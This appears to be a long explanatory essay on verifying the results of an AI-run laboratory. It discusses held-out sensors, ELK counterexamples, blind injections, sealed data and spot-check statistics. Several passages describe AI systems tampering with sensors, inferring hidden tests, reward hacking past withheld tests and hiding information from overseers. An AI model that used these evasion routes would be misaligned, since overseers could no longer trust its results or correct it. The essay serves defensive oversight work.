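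The task was to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some errors may be reasonable disagreements. People shared mistakes too, and Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that another panel of ten models was equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed did not remove the shared errors.

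One way to reduce shared errors is to choose a checker from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach with 15 openly available models from five families. The models judged whether claims were true, and the researchers read each judgment from the model's internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation between their errors. A laboratory may therefore do better with a more accurate checker than with one that merely comes from another company.

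At a lower error rate, the same correlation would matter much more. If two models each failed 1% of the time and their failures had a correlation of 0.26, they would fail together about 27 times as often as independent models. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the correlation stays the same when errors become rare.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Like the residual test, it detects errors only when they produce a contradiction.

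Correlations between pairs of instruments don't determine how often all the instruments fail together. Suppose three instruments each fail half the time, and the first two fail independently. If the third fails only when exactly one of the others does, all three never fail together. If it fails whenever the others both fail or both work, all three fail together a quarter of the time. In both cases, any two of the instruments fail independently of each other.

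Real models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave the same mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. In a test with free-response science questions, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7%. Adding a stronger model can only lower these rates, so they probably overstate how often today's best models would all fail. But they still show that an overseer has to count joint failures directly instead of estimating them from pairwise correlations.

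### Do scientific models share errors too?

These tests used questions and answers, and a model that reads a sensor may behave differently. But scientific models often share training data too. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists ten AI weather models, all trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) finds that differently designed models of molecules and materials represent matter more similarly as they improve. They may all be getting closer to the truth, but similar models are also likely to share some of their remaining mistakes.

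*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) lists the errors of seven AI climate models and five physics-based ones, measured against ERA5. In the period the AI models were trained on, some were too warm and some too cold, and their errors averaged only −0.02 degrees. In the test period, all seven were too cold, by 0.45 degrees on average. Someone who had checked the models' independence only in the training period would have expected their errors to cancel in the test period too.

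The physics-based models erred in both directions and were 0.44 degrees too warm on average. The two groups were therefore about equally far off on average, but the AI models agreed with one another more than three times as closely as the physics-based models did. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the AI models more. Physics-based models can share errors too, and all five overestimated the moisture in the air.

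A human checker isn't fully independent either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that tumours that are hard for radiologists to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. It proposes having people and software judge the same cases and counting how often both are wrong. As far as its authors know, current reporting standards for medical AI do not require this. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) applies the same kind of case-by-case count to medical imaging models built from shared pretrained parts. A powder laboratory could do the same with samples that people had mixed themselves, as long as some were unfamiliar.

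### What a laboratory may not know

Grid operators know H because they know how the power lines connect. A laboratory may have only the AI system's description of H. Suppose the system designed the combined scale and describes its reading as x₁ + x₂, when it is actually x₁ + 2x₂. With true weights of 10 and 4 grams, the first scale shows 10 and the combined scale shows 18. The overseer concludes that the second sample weighs 8 grams, twice its true weight, even though both readings are protected and unaltered.

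The overseer can find the error by measuring H with known weights. A one-gram weight in place of the second sample should raise the combined reading by 1, but here the reading rises by 2. For a linear instrument, one such test for each unknown is enough until the instrument drifts. A short list of such tests is not enough for a learned instrument, as the two iron oxides showed.

Applying the rule that N must exceed 2M requires a limit on M, and counting sensors can give the wrong limit. Five thermometers connected to one data logger count as five independent measurements if they fail one at a time, but an AI system that can rewrite the logger's files can corrupt all five at once. The overseer should therefore count how many parts of the measurement chain the system would have to control separately. By that count, a laboratory with hundreds of sensors and one computer may have only one independent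 measurement.

To calculate Hc, the attacking AI system has to know how every sensor that the overseer will consult responds. Even an unprotected sensor can therefore expose a false result if the AI system doesn't know the sensor exists.

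## Sensors and experiments kept apart from the AI system

A sensor is hard to keep secret from a capable AI system, which may work out that it exists from purchase orders or past inspections. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents that coding agents already reason about hidden tests and how the grader works when they decide what to submit. An overseer therefore needs a protection that still works when the system knows about the sensor.

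In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes leaving some sensors out of the score, so that the system gains nothing by faking them. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem illustrated earlier by the diamond in the vault.

### A score that leaves out some readings

As in the vault, a predictor forecasts what the sensors will show if the system carries out a plan, and a planner searches for the plan with the best forecast. Call the ordinary readings O₁ before the plan and O₂ after it, and the held-out readings H. The predictor learns to forecast all of them, but the planner chooses the actions A that maximize

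E[u(O₂) | do(A), O₁].

This is the expected score u of the later ordinary readings, given the earlier ones and assuming the system carries out A. H does not appear in it.

Suppose a laboratory scores its planner on the share of the target compound reported by the diffraction software. The sensor kept apart from the planner is an electron microscope that maps the elements in individual grains, so unreacted ingredients show up as separate grains.

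| Plan | Score | Microscope images | Do the two agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the best known recipe | 0.40 | Many unreacted grains | Yes |
| Replace the diffraction data | 0.95 | Many unreacted grains | No |
| Replace the diffraction data and the images | 0.95 | Grains of the target only | Yes |

The two dishonest plans have the same score, so the score doesn't favor the one that also fakes the microscope images. If faking the images used any time or computing power that could make the diffraction fake more reliable, the planner would leave the microscope alone, and the overseer would see the contradiction. If it used none, the planner could choose either plan.

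Wentworth's predictor also forecasts H, so the overseer can compare the two forecasts before approving the plan. The drawback is that part of the system learns how the held-out sensors respond. A stricter laboratory would keep H from the predictor too, but would then have to wait for the real readings.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general test for such incentives. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its score. Here, the decision can affect the microscope images, but no arrow leads from the images to the score.

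The diagram has to include what people do with the readings. If an alarm makes the overseer stop the run, and a stopped run scores nothing, then a path leads from the images through the overseer to the score. Wentworth's formula avoids this path because do(A) treats the plan as carried out, so the planner ignores the chance of rejection. A planner that learns from the scores of past runs would take that chance into account.

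Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove such a path. Applied to the laboratory, their method would score each plan using the reading the microscope would give after some default action, such as leaving the furnace off. An alarm would then not lower a plan's score. But the method needs a causal model of the laboratory, because experiments alone generally can't isolate effects that unfold over several steps.

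### One fake that fools both sets

A system may still fool a held-out sensor by accident. Everitt and colleagues' test covers only incentives, and they note that the best plan may change a variable as a side effect. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes two identical cameras on a ceiling, one of them held out. Normally their pictures agree to within about a pixel. If the system puts up a screen far from both cameras to fool the ordinary one, the screen also fools the held-out one, and the pictures still agree.

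Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the thing the system might affect is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a thing to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. They call proving stability an open challenge.

Another commenter points out that the problem gets worse as the number of ordinary sensors grows. A system can fool one camera by putting a picture in front of its lens. To fool a large grid of cameras, it is probably easier to make a counterfeit diamond, which also fools the few cameras that are held out. Similarly, a planner scored on one diffraction file might edit the file, and the microscope would expose the fake. If the score also included several other instruments, the easiest fake might be a genuine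 sample of the target left over from an earlier run, which the microscope would not expose. Adding an instrument to the score can make the held-out ones less useful, even as it makes the score harder to fake.

Programming agents have already found shortcuts of this kind. *EvilGenie* (2025) shows agents some tests and withholds others. In three cases, an agent used a shortcut that passed both sets because the tests for that problem were poorly spread over the possible inputs.

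The same commenter concludes that held-out sensors work best when they record a kind of signal the system was never scored on, and when faking that signal takes separate work. Sensors with different sensitivities to manipulation have a similar advantage. A second microscope would not help detect the leftover sample. A scale that weighs each crucible as it leaves the furnace and again just before the measurement could reveal the swap, unless the weights happened to match.

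Wentworth also considers an outside thief, who has a reason to fool every sensor. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, a counterfeit will lack it, and a comparison with earlier footage will show the difference. A laboratory could create such a flaw by adding a harmless trace of a rare element to one ingredient. The comparison fails if the tampering began before the first honest reading, because there is then nothing genuine to compare with. Wentworth has no solution for a thief who knows the diamond perfectly. A thief who can run the detector can check its result and change the plan, so the laboratory should keep both the sensor and the comparison software out of the AI system's reach.

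An alarm does not prove tampering either. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is not necessarily cheating. Its programmer may have overlooked a case. Before using a held-out sensor, an overseer should measure how often it disagrees with the ordinary ones on samples that people made themselves.

### How a check wears out

An alarm helps an overseer only if they act on it. But a commenter warned Wentworth that held-out data are "the sort of precaution which can be used once". If people redesign a system until the alarm stops, they select for systems that don't set it off, including both honest systems and ones that fool the held-out sensors too. Wentworth replied that this was exactly correct.

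How quickly the check loses value depends on what people do after an alarm. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, works through an example about AI systems in general. Suppose that 10% of designs produce an honest system, and that a check passes 90% of honest systems and 10% of dishonest ones. If the developers discard each system that fails and try another design at random, then

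0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 of all systems are honest and pass

0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 are dishonest and pass.

Half of the systems that pass are therefore honest. If the developers instead train each system until it passes, and a dishonest system needs only a small change to pass, nearly every system will pass. The share of honest systems among those that pass will probably stay near 10%.

Even starting afresh has a cost. Another commenter on Wentworth's post argues that the check can work more than once, but that each alarm makes the next pass weaker evidence. Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that honest systems are easy or hard to produce, with these made-up proportions:

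| | Honest | Fakes only the ordinary readings | Fakes all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is easy | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Honesty is hard | 10% | 70% | 20% |

Only the systems in the middle column set off the alarm. If the first system passes, the probability that it is honest is 80%. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability that the second is honest is 60%. For a system that passes after two failures it is 43%, and after three it is 36%. The probability falls even though the sensor is as good as before and nobody has trained against it, because each alarm is evidence that honesty is hard to achieve. If it is, most systems that pass are fooling every sensor.

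A reply to the Alignment Forum post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, raises the same problem. Different designs come from the same community and often from the same data, so one failure should lower confidence in the rest. The reply also argues that training against a check is sometimes worthwhile. If training raised the share of honest systems from 10% to 60%, developers would do better than the 50% above, even if every system then passed the check and developers could no longer use it to tell which were honest. However, the reply advises against training on a check meant for measurement, and a held-out sensor is such a check.

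The commenters on Wentworth's post largely settled their dispute. The one who had written "once" agreed that there was nothing special about the number, but wanted safety teams to treat the check as a final safeguard that should never be triggered. If it was, the team should start over and argue for a new design. This commenter thought a team that planned on several attempts would probably make too many and fool itself. The other commenter suggested several levels of held-out data, each used only after a system has passed the previous one.

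Held-out data also becomes less reliable when it is reused. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, gave a simulated analyst 20,000 records, half of them held out. Each record contained 10,000 random numbers and one of two labels, assigned at random. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a rule for predicting the label. The rule appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the held-out half, but its true accuracy was 50% because the numbers had no relation to the labels. The estimate was too high because the analyst had used the held-out half both to choose the variables and to test the rule.

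The proposed remedy is to reveal as little as possible about the held-out data. In one version, the check returns only "pass" or "alarm", and it stops returning results after a fixed number of alarms. If designers learn about the data only through these results, they can arrive at no more designs than there are possible sequences of results. The probability that the check misleads them is multiplied by at most that number.

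Alarms weaken the check's guarantee much faster than passes do. For 99 answers, there is one possible sequence with no alarms, 100 with at most one, 4,951 with at most two, and about 75 million with at most five. If a single check misleads one time in a million, the chance of being misled after 99 answers is guaranteed to be no more than 0.01% with one alarm allowed and about 0.5% with two. With five, there is no guarantee.

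The theorem concerns a fixed set of data, whereas a physical sensor takes a fresh reading of each sample. The random noise differs between readings, so designers can't fit a system to it. But the sensor's blind spots stay the same, and designers who keep adjusting a system may end up with faults the sensor can't detect. The theorem is only a guide for laboratories, but it supports the rule that the overseer should tell designers that an alarm went off without showing them the reading that triggered it. If they need detailed readings to repair an accidental fault, those should come from a separate sensor, much as Dwork and colleagues suggest a separate set of data for corrections.

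### Models that predict the extra sensors

In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report on the diamond in the vault, describes several ways such protections could fail. One concerns the reporter, the part of the system that people train to answer questions about the diamond. If the people who label its training answers also see a second set of sensors that the system has not been asked to predict, the reporter could learn to predict those sensors too and give the answer a person would infer from both sets.

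Christiano argues that accounting for extra sensors need not be much harder for the AI system than predicting what people infer from the ordinary ones. The system might notice the extra sensors or guess their positions from what the overseer has done before. It doesn't have to be certain that a sensor exists, because when in doubt it can predict what the sensor would show and assume that a person will see it.

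This argument rules out relying on secrecy, but it doesn't rule out Wentworth's proposal, in which the system may know all about the held-out sensors and still gains nothing by faking them. The two arguments apply to different parts of a system. In a laboratory, a planner that gains nothing by faking the microscope's images could work alongside a reporter whose training rewards it for agreeing with people who have seen those images. The overseer should then trust the microscope more than the reporter.

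**Sensors that nobody has built.** An overseer might save money by training a model to predict any sensor's reading from its description, and then asking about sensors that don't exist. But the training data only describes sensors that someone installed. If a model can infer that a sensor is missing, it could treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data. Christiano thinks this may be the most natural behaviour for a model that represents the world accurately. The overseer would then learn nothing about the diamond from the prediction.

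A system might also search for sensors and tamper with any it found. It would then be unclear what a correct prediction for an imaginary sensor is. If that sensor had existed, the system would have tampered with it too, so the "correct" reading might be the false one.

An overseer could reduce the first problem by building some of the sensors after the model has committed to its predictions. Suppose the model predicts readings for 20 possible sensors and gets five wrong. If the overseer then builds one of the 20 at random, the chance of finding an error is 25%. Over ten such rounds, each with new sensors, the chance of finding at least one error is about 94%. This procedure gives no protection if the system can tamper with the sensor once it is built.

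### Experiments that an AI system proposes

People could also wait until the system has acted and then ask another AI system for an experiment that would show whether something is wrong. In Christiano's example, an AI guides people through building an X-ray machine, which reveals that the vault is empty.

There may be no such experiment if the system has already tampered with the sensors that record the result or the machinery that carries out the experiment. People might not be able to trust even the sensors that the system itself relies on, because it could hide the information it needs in tiny variations of an innocent-looking video.

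An experiment can also create the evidence it is meant to find. An AI system asked to reveal tampering might propose steps that tamper with the sensors and then display the damage. If it can do this whether or not anyone had tampered with them before, the result doesn't show whether earlier tampering occurred. People could allow only experiments they fully understand, but Christiano doubts that such experiments would be enough against a very capable system.

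Another possible test is to count the steps in an experiment. If exposing earlier tampering takes fewer steps than carrying out new tampering, a short experiment that produces suspicious evidence would point to earlier tampering. Christiano shows how this could fail. Suppose that tampering takes 10N + 100 steps and undoing it takes N steps, where N is a whole number that measures how thorough the tampering was. The simplest new tampering, with N = 1, takes 110 steps, so earlier tampering with N above 110 would take more steps to undo than the simplest new tampering takes to carry out.

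| State of the vault | Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to produce suspicious evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 110, by tampering from scratch |
| N = 10 | 200 | 10, by undoing |
| N = 100 | 1,100 | 100, by undoing |
| N = 200 | 2,100 | 200, by undoing |

At N = 10, the test works well because undoing the tampering takes 10 steps, far fewer than the 110 needed to tamper from scratch. Christiano gives N = 100 as an example of failure, saying that undoing would take more steps than tampering from scratch, but by his formula it takes slightly fewer, 100 against 110. His argument holds at N = 200, where the vault that the system tampered with most looks the least suspicious. If people could still produce suspicious evidence in that vault by tampering afresh in 110 steps, it would look just like the untouched vault, and the test would still fail.

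Christiano also considers interrupting a plan halfway, or comparing it with similar plans that lead to visible tampering. A system could defeat the comparison by choosing a plan that fails if any part of it changes. In his extreme example, the system commits at the start to a digital fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the system's power if it departs from them. Any small change to the plan then prevents the tampering, so comparing similar plans reveals no visible tampering.

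### Which failures a laboratory faces now

Christiano claims only that these failures are possible and does not estimate how likely they are. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports on a contest with 197 proposals. It deals briefly with ideas for adding sensors or making them harder to tamper with, because the Center is mainly interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. A laboratory, by contrast, benefits a good deal from ruling out the easy kinds of tampering.

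The most extreme counterexamples need a system far more capable than a robot arm that moves crucibles between a furnace and a diffractometer. Such an arm can't secretly rebuild an electron microscope in another room. Christiano imagines an army of tiny machines that replaces the objects in a room and fakes the result of almost any experiment. Tampering that physically resists every attempt to undo it would need similar control over the surroundings.

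A system that searches for sensors and alters their readings is already a realistic concern in software. An agent with broad access to the laboratory's network could list the connected instruments and change their files. If the microscope stores its images on a server that the agent can write to, leaving those images out of the score removes the agent's motive for changing them but not its ability to. The microscope should have its own computer and storage, with no connection to the agent, and a person should carry the sample to it.

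Inferring hidden checks is also possible with current technology, as the coding agents show. Current systems can also fool a held-out sensor by accident, and a check can already become less effective when developers redesign a system after every alarm. Predictions for sensors that nobody has built are doubtful even when they don't come from a clever model, since learned instruments often fail on inputs unlike their training data.

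The likelier danger today with experiments proposed by an AI system is that the test can't expose the fault. For one of the A-Lab's compounds, the peak that would have settled the structure lay just outside the range of the scans. A longer scan over the same range, had an agent proposed one, would have produced a cleaner pattern but left the question open. Before running a proposed experiment, an overseer can ask what each rival explanation predicts and refuse the test if the predictions are the same. A crystallographer can use Bragg's law to calculate where a missing peak should appear, without relying on the agent.

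The danger is greater if a laboratory also lets the AI system design or install the held-out sensor. The system could then build a flaw into the sensor before the first reading, and the overseer would have no reliable reading to compare with later ones.

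## Reference instruments and spot checks run by people

An overseer who can't trust an AI-built sensor needs some measurements that people control from start to finish. Few laboratories have the resources to measure everything twice, so people have to choose which reference measurements to make and how many results to check. Gravitational-wave observatories are a good example because their staff have to show that they can measure movements much smaller than a proton.

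### A second method based on different physics

LIGO's operators calibrate a detector by moving one of its mirrors a known distance. A device called a photon calibrator shines a separate laser on the mirror, and the light pushes it. If the laser's power swings by P watts either way at a frequency f, a mirror of mass m moves by

x = 2P / [c m (2πf)²]

in each direction, where c is the speed of light. With one watt, a 40-kilogram mirror and 100 Hz, x is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, or a quarter of a proton's width. The laser power is the hardest of these quantities to measure accurately, and a 1% error in it becomes a 1% error in everything the detector measures.

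Bhattacharjee, Grimaud and colleagues (2026) recall in *Improved accuracy of the reference photon calibration standards* that the calibrations of LIGO and the Italian detector Virgo once differed by about 4%. The teams found the error when they calibrated both observatories' power sensors against a travelling sensor that NIST had calibrated. An error of that size makes a source look 4% nearer or farther than it is, which changes the volume of space searched by about 12%. A shared standard removes such differences, but any error in the standard affects every observatory that uses it by the same amount.

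Virgo has since added a Newtonian calibrator, which spins heavy masses near a mirror so that their changing gravitational pull moves it. The movement depends on masses and distances, not on laser power, so a faulty power sensor can't cause errors in both calibrators. *Advanced Virgo during the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA fourth observing run* (2026) gives the Newtonian calibrator's uncertainty as 0.17%, a third of the photon calibrator's. The Virgo team therefore recalibrated the photon calibrator to match the Newtonian one just before the run began in May 2023.

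Adjusting the photon calibrator to agree with another method made it more accurate but less independent. After such an adjustment, agreement between the two methods no longer shows that either is right, though a later disagreement would still reveal drift. A laboratory should record how far two methods differ before it corrects one to match the other.

Both calibrators also work by pushing on a mirror, which a gravitational wave does not do. Physicists understand the difference well, and it matters only at high frequencies. Occasionally a real event provides a check that doesn't depend on pushing a mirror. General relativity predicts the shape of the signal from two merging black holes, and *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2026) reports that physicists used a merger detected in September 2024 to cross-check the calibration of LIGO's Hanford detector.

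In the powder laboratory, elemental analysis is the obvious second method, but it can't distinguish rutile from anatase, two crystal forms of titanium dioxide that diffraction separates easily. The two methods are most useful together because they fail on different samples.

### Known signals

People can also put a known signal into the instrument and see whether it comes out correctly. LIGO's staff do this with the photon calibrator, which can move a mirror just as a chosen gravitational wave would. *Monitoring of Continuous-Wave Hardware Injections in LIGO Interferometers* (Baxi, Leviton and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 artificial signals, each imitating a spinning neutron star, that ran almost continuously during the latest observing run. Six are strong enough to recover from a single day's data, so a daily check can catch a sudden fault such as an accidental time delay or a reversed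 sign in the electronics. The other 12 test slower changes, and the measured strength of one took three to four months to settle near its true value.

On average, the recovered signals were 0.8% too weak at Hanford and 1.1% too weak at LIGO's other detector, in Livingston, Louisiana. Both figures are within the known uncertainty of the calibrator. The signals also pass through the software that removes bursts of noise, so they would show whether it damages real signals.

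After LIGO's first two detections, physicists physically injected ten imitations of each signal into the detectors. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) reports that the search missed one imitation of the first event because chance noise pushed it just below the threshold in one detector. A burst of noise weakened another. The physicists also add far more simulated signals directly to the data, which tests only the software. The physical injections show whether those simulated signals are realistic.

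A powder laboratory can run a similar check by mixing a known compound into a sample. If an operator adds silicon until it makes up 5% of the weight, the software should report 5% silicon, and every other compound's share should fall to 95% of its previous value. This would catch a misaligned sample or a program that returns a stored answer, but it would not show whether the software can identify an unfamiliar compound.

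**Blind injections.** The tests above are open, so everyone knows what to expect. For earlier LIGO runs, a small team injected signals without telling anyone else whether or when it had done so. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes the best-known case. In September 2010 a strong signal appeared, apparently from two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major. Analysts calculated that noise would produce a signal like it only once in 7,000 years. The collaborations alerted telescopes, wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. In March 2011 they opened an envelope in front of about 300 people in California and learned that the signal had been injected.

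The analysts had found the signal, but two details of their result didn't match the simulation. The secret team had simulated a neutron star and a black hole, in a different part of the sky from where the analysts had placed the source. Within hours the scientists traced both discrepancies to the injection, which had used an outdated model of the wave and the wrong sign at one detector. When a result disagrees with a reference, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

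An earlier blind injection had exposed a weakness in data selection that an open test, run while the ground was still, would not have revealed. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the search found the signal, but a data-quality rule rejected it because the ground at Livingston was shaking at the time.

Laboratories that inject secret test signals need good records of them. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, reanalysed LIGO data from 2007 and found what looked like a merger of two neutron stars, eight years before the first recognized detection of gravitational waves. Their software estimated that noise would produce such a candidate less than once in a billion years, and no list of injections included it. They could identify it as a test only because LIGO had stored the commands sent to the magnets that moved the mirrors, and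 the same signal appeared there. An AI system with access to such a channel could identify the test signals, so the laboratory should let only people read it.

### Blind reference samples

A blind reference sample has a composition that people know, and it reaches the instrument disguised as ordinary work. Forensic laboratories have shown that such samples can go unrecognized. *Implementation of a blind quality control program in a forensic laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) describes how quality staff in Houston invented cases and submitted them as real ones. Analysts recognized 51, or about 6%, of the 901 invented cases that the laboratory completed between 2015 and 2018.

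Software may be better than a busy analyst at recognizing reference samples. For example, a test powder might be purer than the laboratory's usual products or arrive at an unusual time. An overseer can check for such clues by training a separate program to tell reference samples from ordinary ones, using everything the AI system can see. If that program does better than chance, the samples aren't blind.

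The set also has to include samples without the target compound, because otherwise it can't reveal false positives. Even a well-disguised set measures errors only on materials that people already know how to make and identify, and no reference sample exists for a compound that a laboratory claims is new.

### Sealed data and repetition elsewhere

An AI system with access to the archive could alter a measurement after it was recorded. A laboratory can guard against this with little effort by computing a digital fingerprint of each file when the detector finishes and sending the fingerprint to someone outside the laboratory. The standard function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint, so the fingerprints for ten thousand scans take up only 320 kilobytes. If anyone changes a single count in a diffraction pattern, about half of the fingerprint's bits change, and nobody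 knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

A fingerprint shows that a file has changed but can't restore the original, so the laboratory also needs a copy that the system can't write to. The laboratory should number the scans in sequence, so that people can tell if the system leaves out an inconvenient one. Sealing can't correct data that were already false, so the device that makes the seal should sit between the detector and the first computer that the AI system controls.

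Repeating a measurement in another laboratory catches some of what sealing misses, because it starts again from the physical sample. NIST and Germany's national measurement institute, PTB, spent almost three years taking turns measuring the same two travelling sensors for LIGO and Virgo. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the two institutes agreed to within about 0.2%. But when the observatories used those sensors to calibrate their own standards, the results varied much more than the known uncertainties would explain. The physicists concluded that both observatories have unidentified sources of error, which a single careful calibration would not have revealed.

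A second laboratory that copies the first one's method also copies any errors in that method, so the repetition catches only local faults, such as a contaminated furnace, a misaligned diffractometer or an altered file. To catch an error in the method, the second laboratory has to choose its own method.

### An instrument simple enough to inspect

All these checks depend on equipment that people can trust, and arms-control researchers have studied how to build it. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads must show inspectors that the objects it presents are real warheads, without revealing how they work. An instrument called an information barrier would measure each object's radiation and display only "pass" or "fail". The host country must be sure that the instrument leaks no secrets, and the inspectors need to know that the host hasn't rigged it.

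Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that, after almost 30 years of research, no instrument for verifying dismantlement had satisfied both sides. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics. Their own earlier prototype ran Linux on an 866 MHz processor and was far too complex for anyone to inspect fully.

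Kütt and Glaser's next prototype used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser argue that such a weak processor leaves little room for hidden functions. It is also implausible that anyone in the 1970s built in a flaw to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet designed.

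The measurement has four steps:

1. A gamma ray strikes a sodium iodide crystal and makes a flash of light. A light sensor turns the flash into a voltage pulse, which is higher for a more energetic ray.
2. The computer sorts each pulse by height into one of 256 channels and stops after 262,144 pulses. At a typical 2,000 pulses a second, this takes a little over two minutes.
3. It corrects the energy scale using welding rods wrapped around the crystal. The rods contain thorium, which produces a peak at a known energy.
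4. It merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares the counts M with a template T, recorded earlier from a trusted object:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ.

If a bin should contain 10,000 counts, chance alone typically shifts the count by about 100, which adds 1 to the sum. An excess of 500 counts adds 25. The prototype rejects an object if the sum exceeds 100, a threshold that the two sides would negotiate in a real inspection. The program is about 4,000 bytes, so both sides could read every instruction.

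The researchers used a cobalt-60 source to represent a genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added to represent a fake. Across 150 measurements of each, the scores clearly separated the two. The old computer also recorded spectra about as well as a modern system, because the crystal limits the sharpness of both.

Nobody has tried the prototype on a real warhead. Someone could hide a different chip inside a 6502's casing, so the researchers plan to use X-ray microscopy to compare chips with the known circuit. Even a computer nobody has tampered with would pass a decoy that emits the right radiation, and the template is useful only if the object it was made from was a genuine warhead. Inspectors might get a genuine one by picking a warhead at random from a missile.

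A powder laboratory has no secrets to protect, so its simple instrument can display everything. The instrument could answer a single question, such as whether the A-Lab's oxide of magnesium and nickel has the peak near 21.1 degrees that an ordered crystal would show. Using a motor, an X-ray counter and a page of code, it could count X-rays at that angle and on either side of it. With 400 background counts at each position, a peak of 100 extra counts would be nearly four times the random error. A student could check the whole device, though it could not identify an unknown powder.

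### The Volkswagen road tests

Trustworthy equipment is not enough if the system being measured can detect the test. Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University reported the classic example in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They put portable gas analysers in three diesel cars and drove the cars on ordinary roads. US rules allowed 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

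| Car | Nitrogen oxides on five road routes, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | At or below, except on a hilly rural route |

Both Volkswagens met the limit on rollers in an official laboratory. The BMW's results also made it unlikely that the portable analysers read too high.

The study did not establish the cause. Regulators spent more than a year on follow-up tests, during which Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced, in a notice of violation, that about 482,000 cars in the United States contained software that recognized the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times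 the limit.

The laboratory's analysers had been accurate, and repeating the official test or adding a second analyser would only have produced more passes. The road tests worked because they measured the same gas under conditions that the software did not treat as a test. The engineers didn't need to know that the software existed. Three cars were enough because every car of the affected models had the fault. Most faults in a laboratory's results are rarer, so finding them depends on how many checks people run.

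### How many results to check

Suppose a fraction f of a laboratory's results are bad, and people check n of them at random. Each check misses the bad results with probability 1 − f, so all n miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad result, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f),

rounded up. If 5% of the results are bad, 59 checks are enough. If 1% are bad, it takes 299, and if one in a thousand is bad, it takes 2,995. A good approximation is 3 divided by f. The size of the archive hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

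For a small batch, the formula asks for too many checks, because each good result that people set aside makes the rest more suspect. The A-Lab's correction left 4 inconclusive results out of 40. With n checks, the chance of missing all four is

(40 − n)(39 − n)(38 − n)(37 − n) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37).

This is 5.3% for 20 checks and 4.2% for 21, so 21 checks are needed. That is fewer than the 29 given by the formula for a large archive, but still more than half the batch.

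The calculation assumes that a check always detects a bad result. If the reference method detects only 80% of them, a 5% rate of bad results looks like 4%, and the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 74. Finding no bad results in 59 checks supports only the claim that fewer than about 5% of the archive's results are bad, so an archive of 10,000 could still contain several hundred.

People must choose the checks at random, and only after the results are fixed. If the AI system can predict which samples they will check, it can be careful with those and careless or dishonest with the others, and the chance of catching it falls to zero however large n is. If it can still edit its results after the draw, it can repair the ones that people picked. In one workable procedure, the system submits its full list of results, an outside party receives the list's fingerprint, and people then draw the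 sample numbers, with dice if necessary. The laboratory also has to keep some of every sample so that there is material left to check.

Random checks are a poor way to protect a few important claims. If 10 of 1,000 results are headline discoveries, 59 random checks will miss all 10 more than half the time. People should check every headline discovery and sample the rest.

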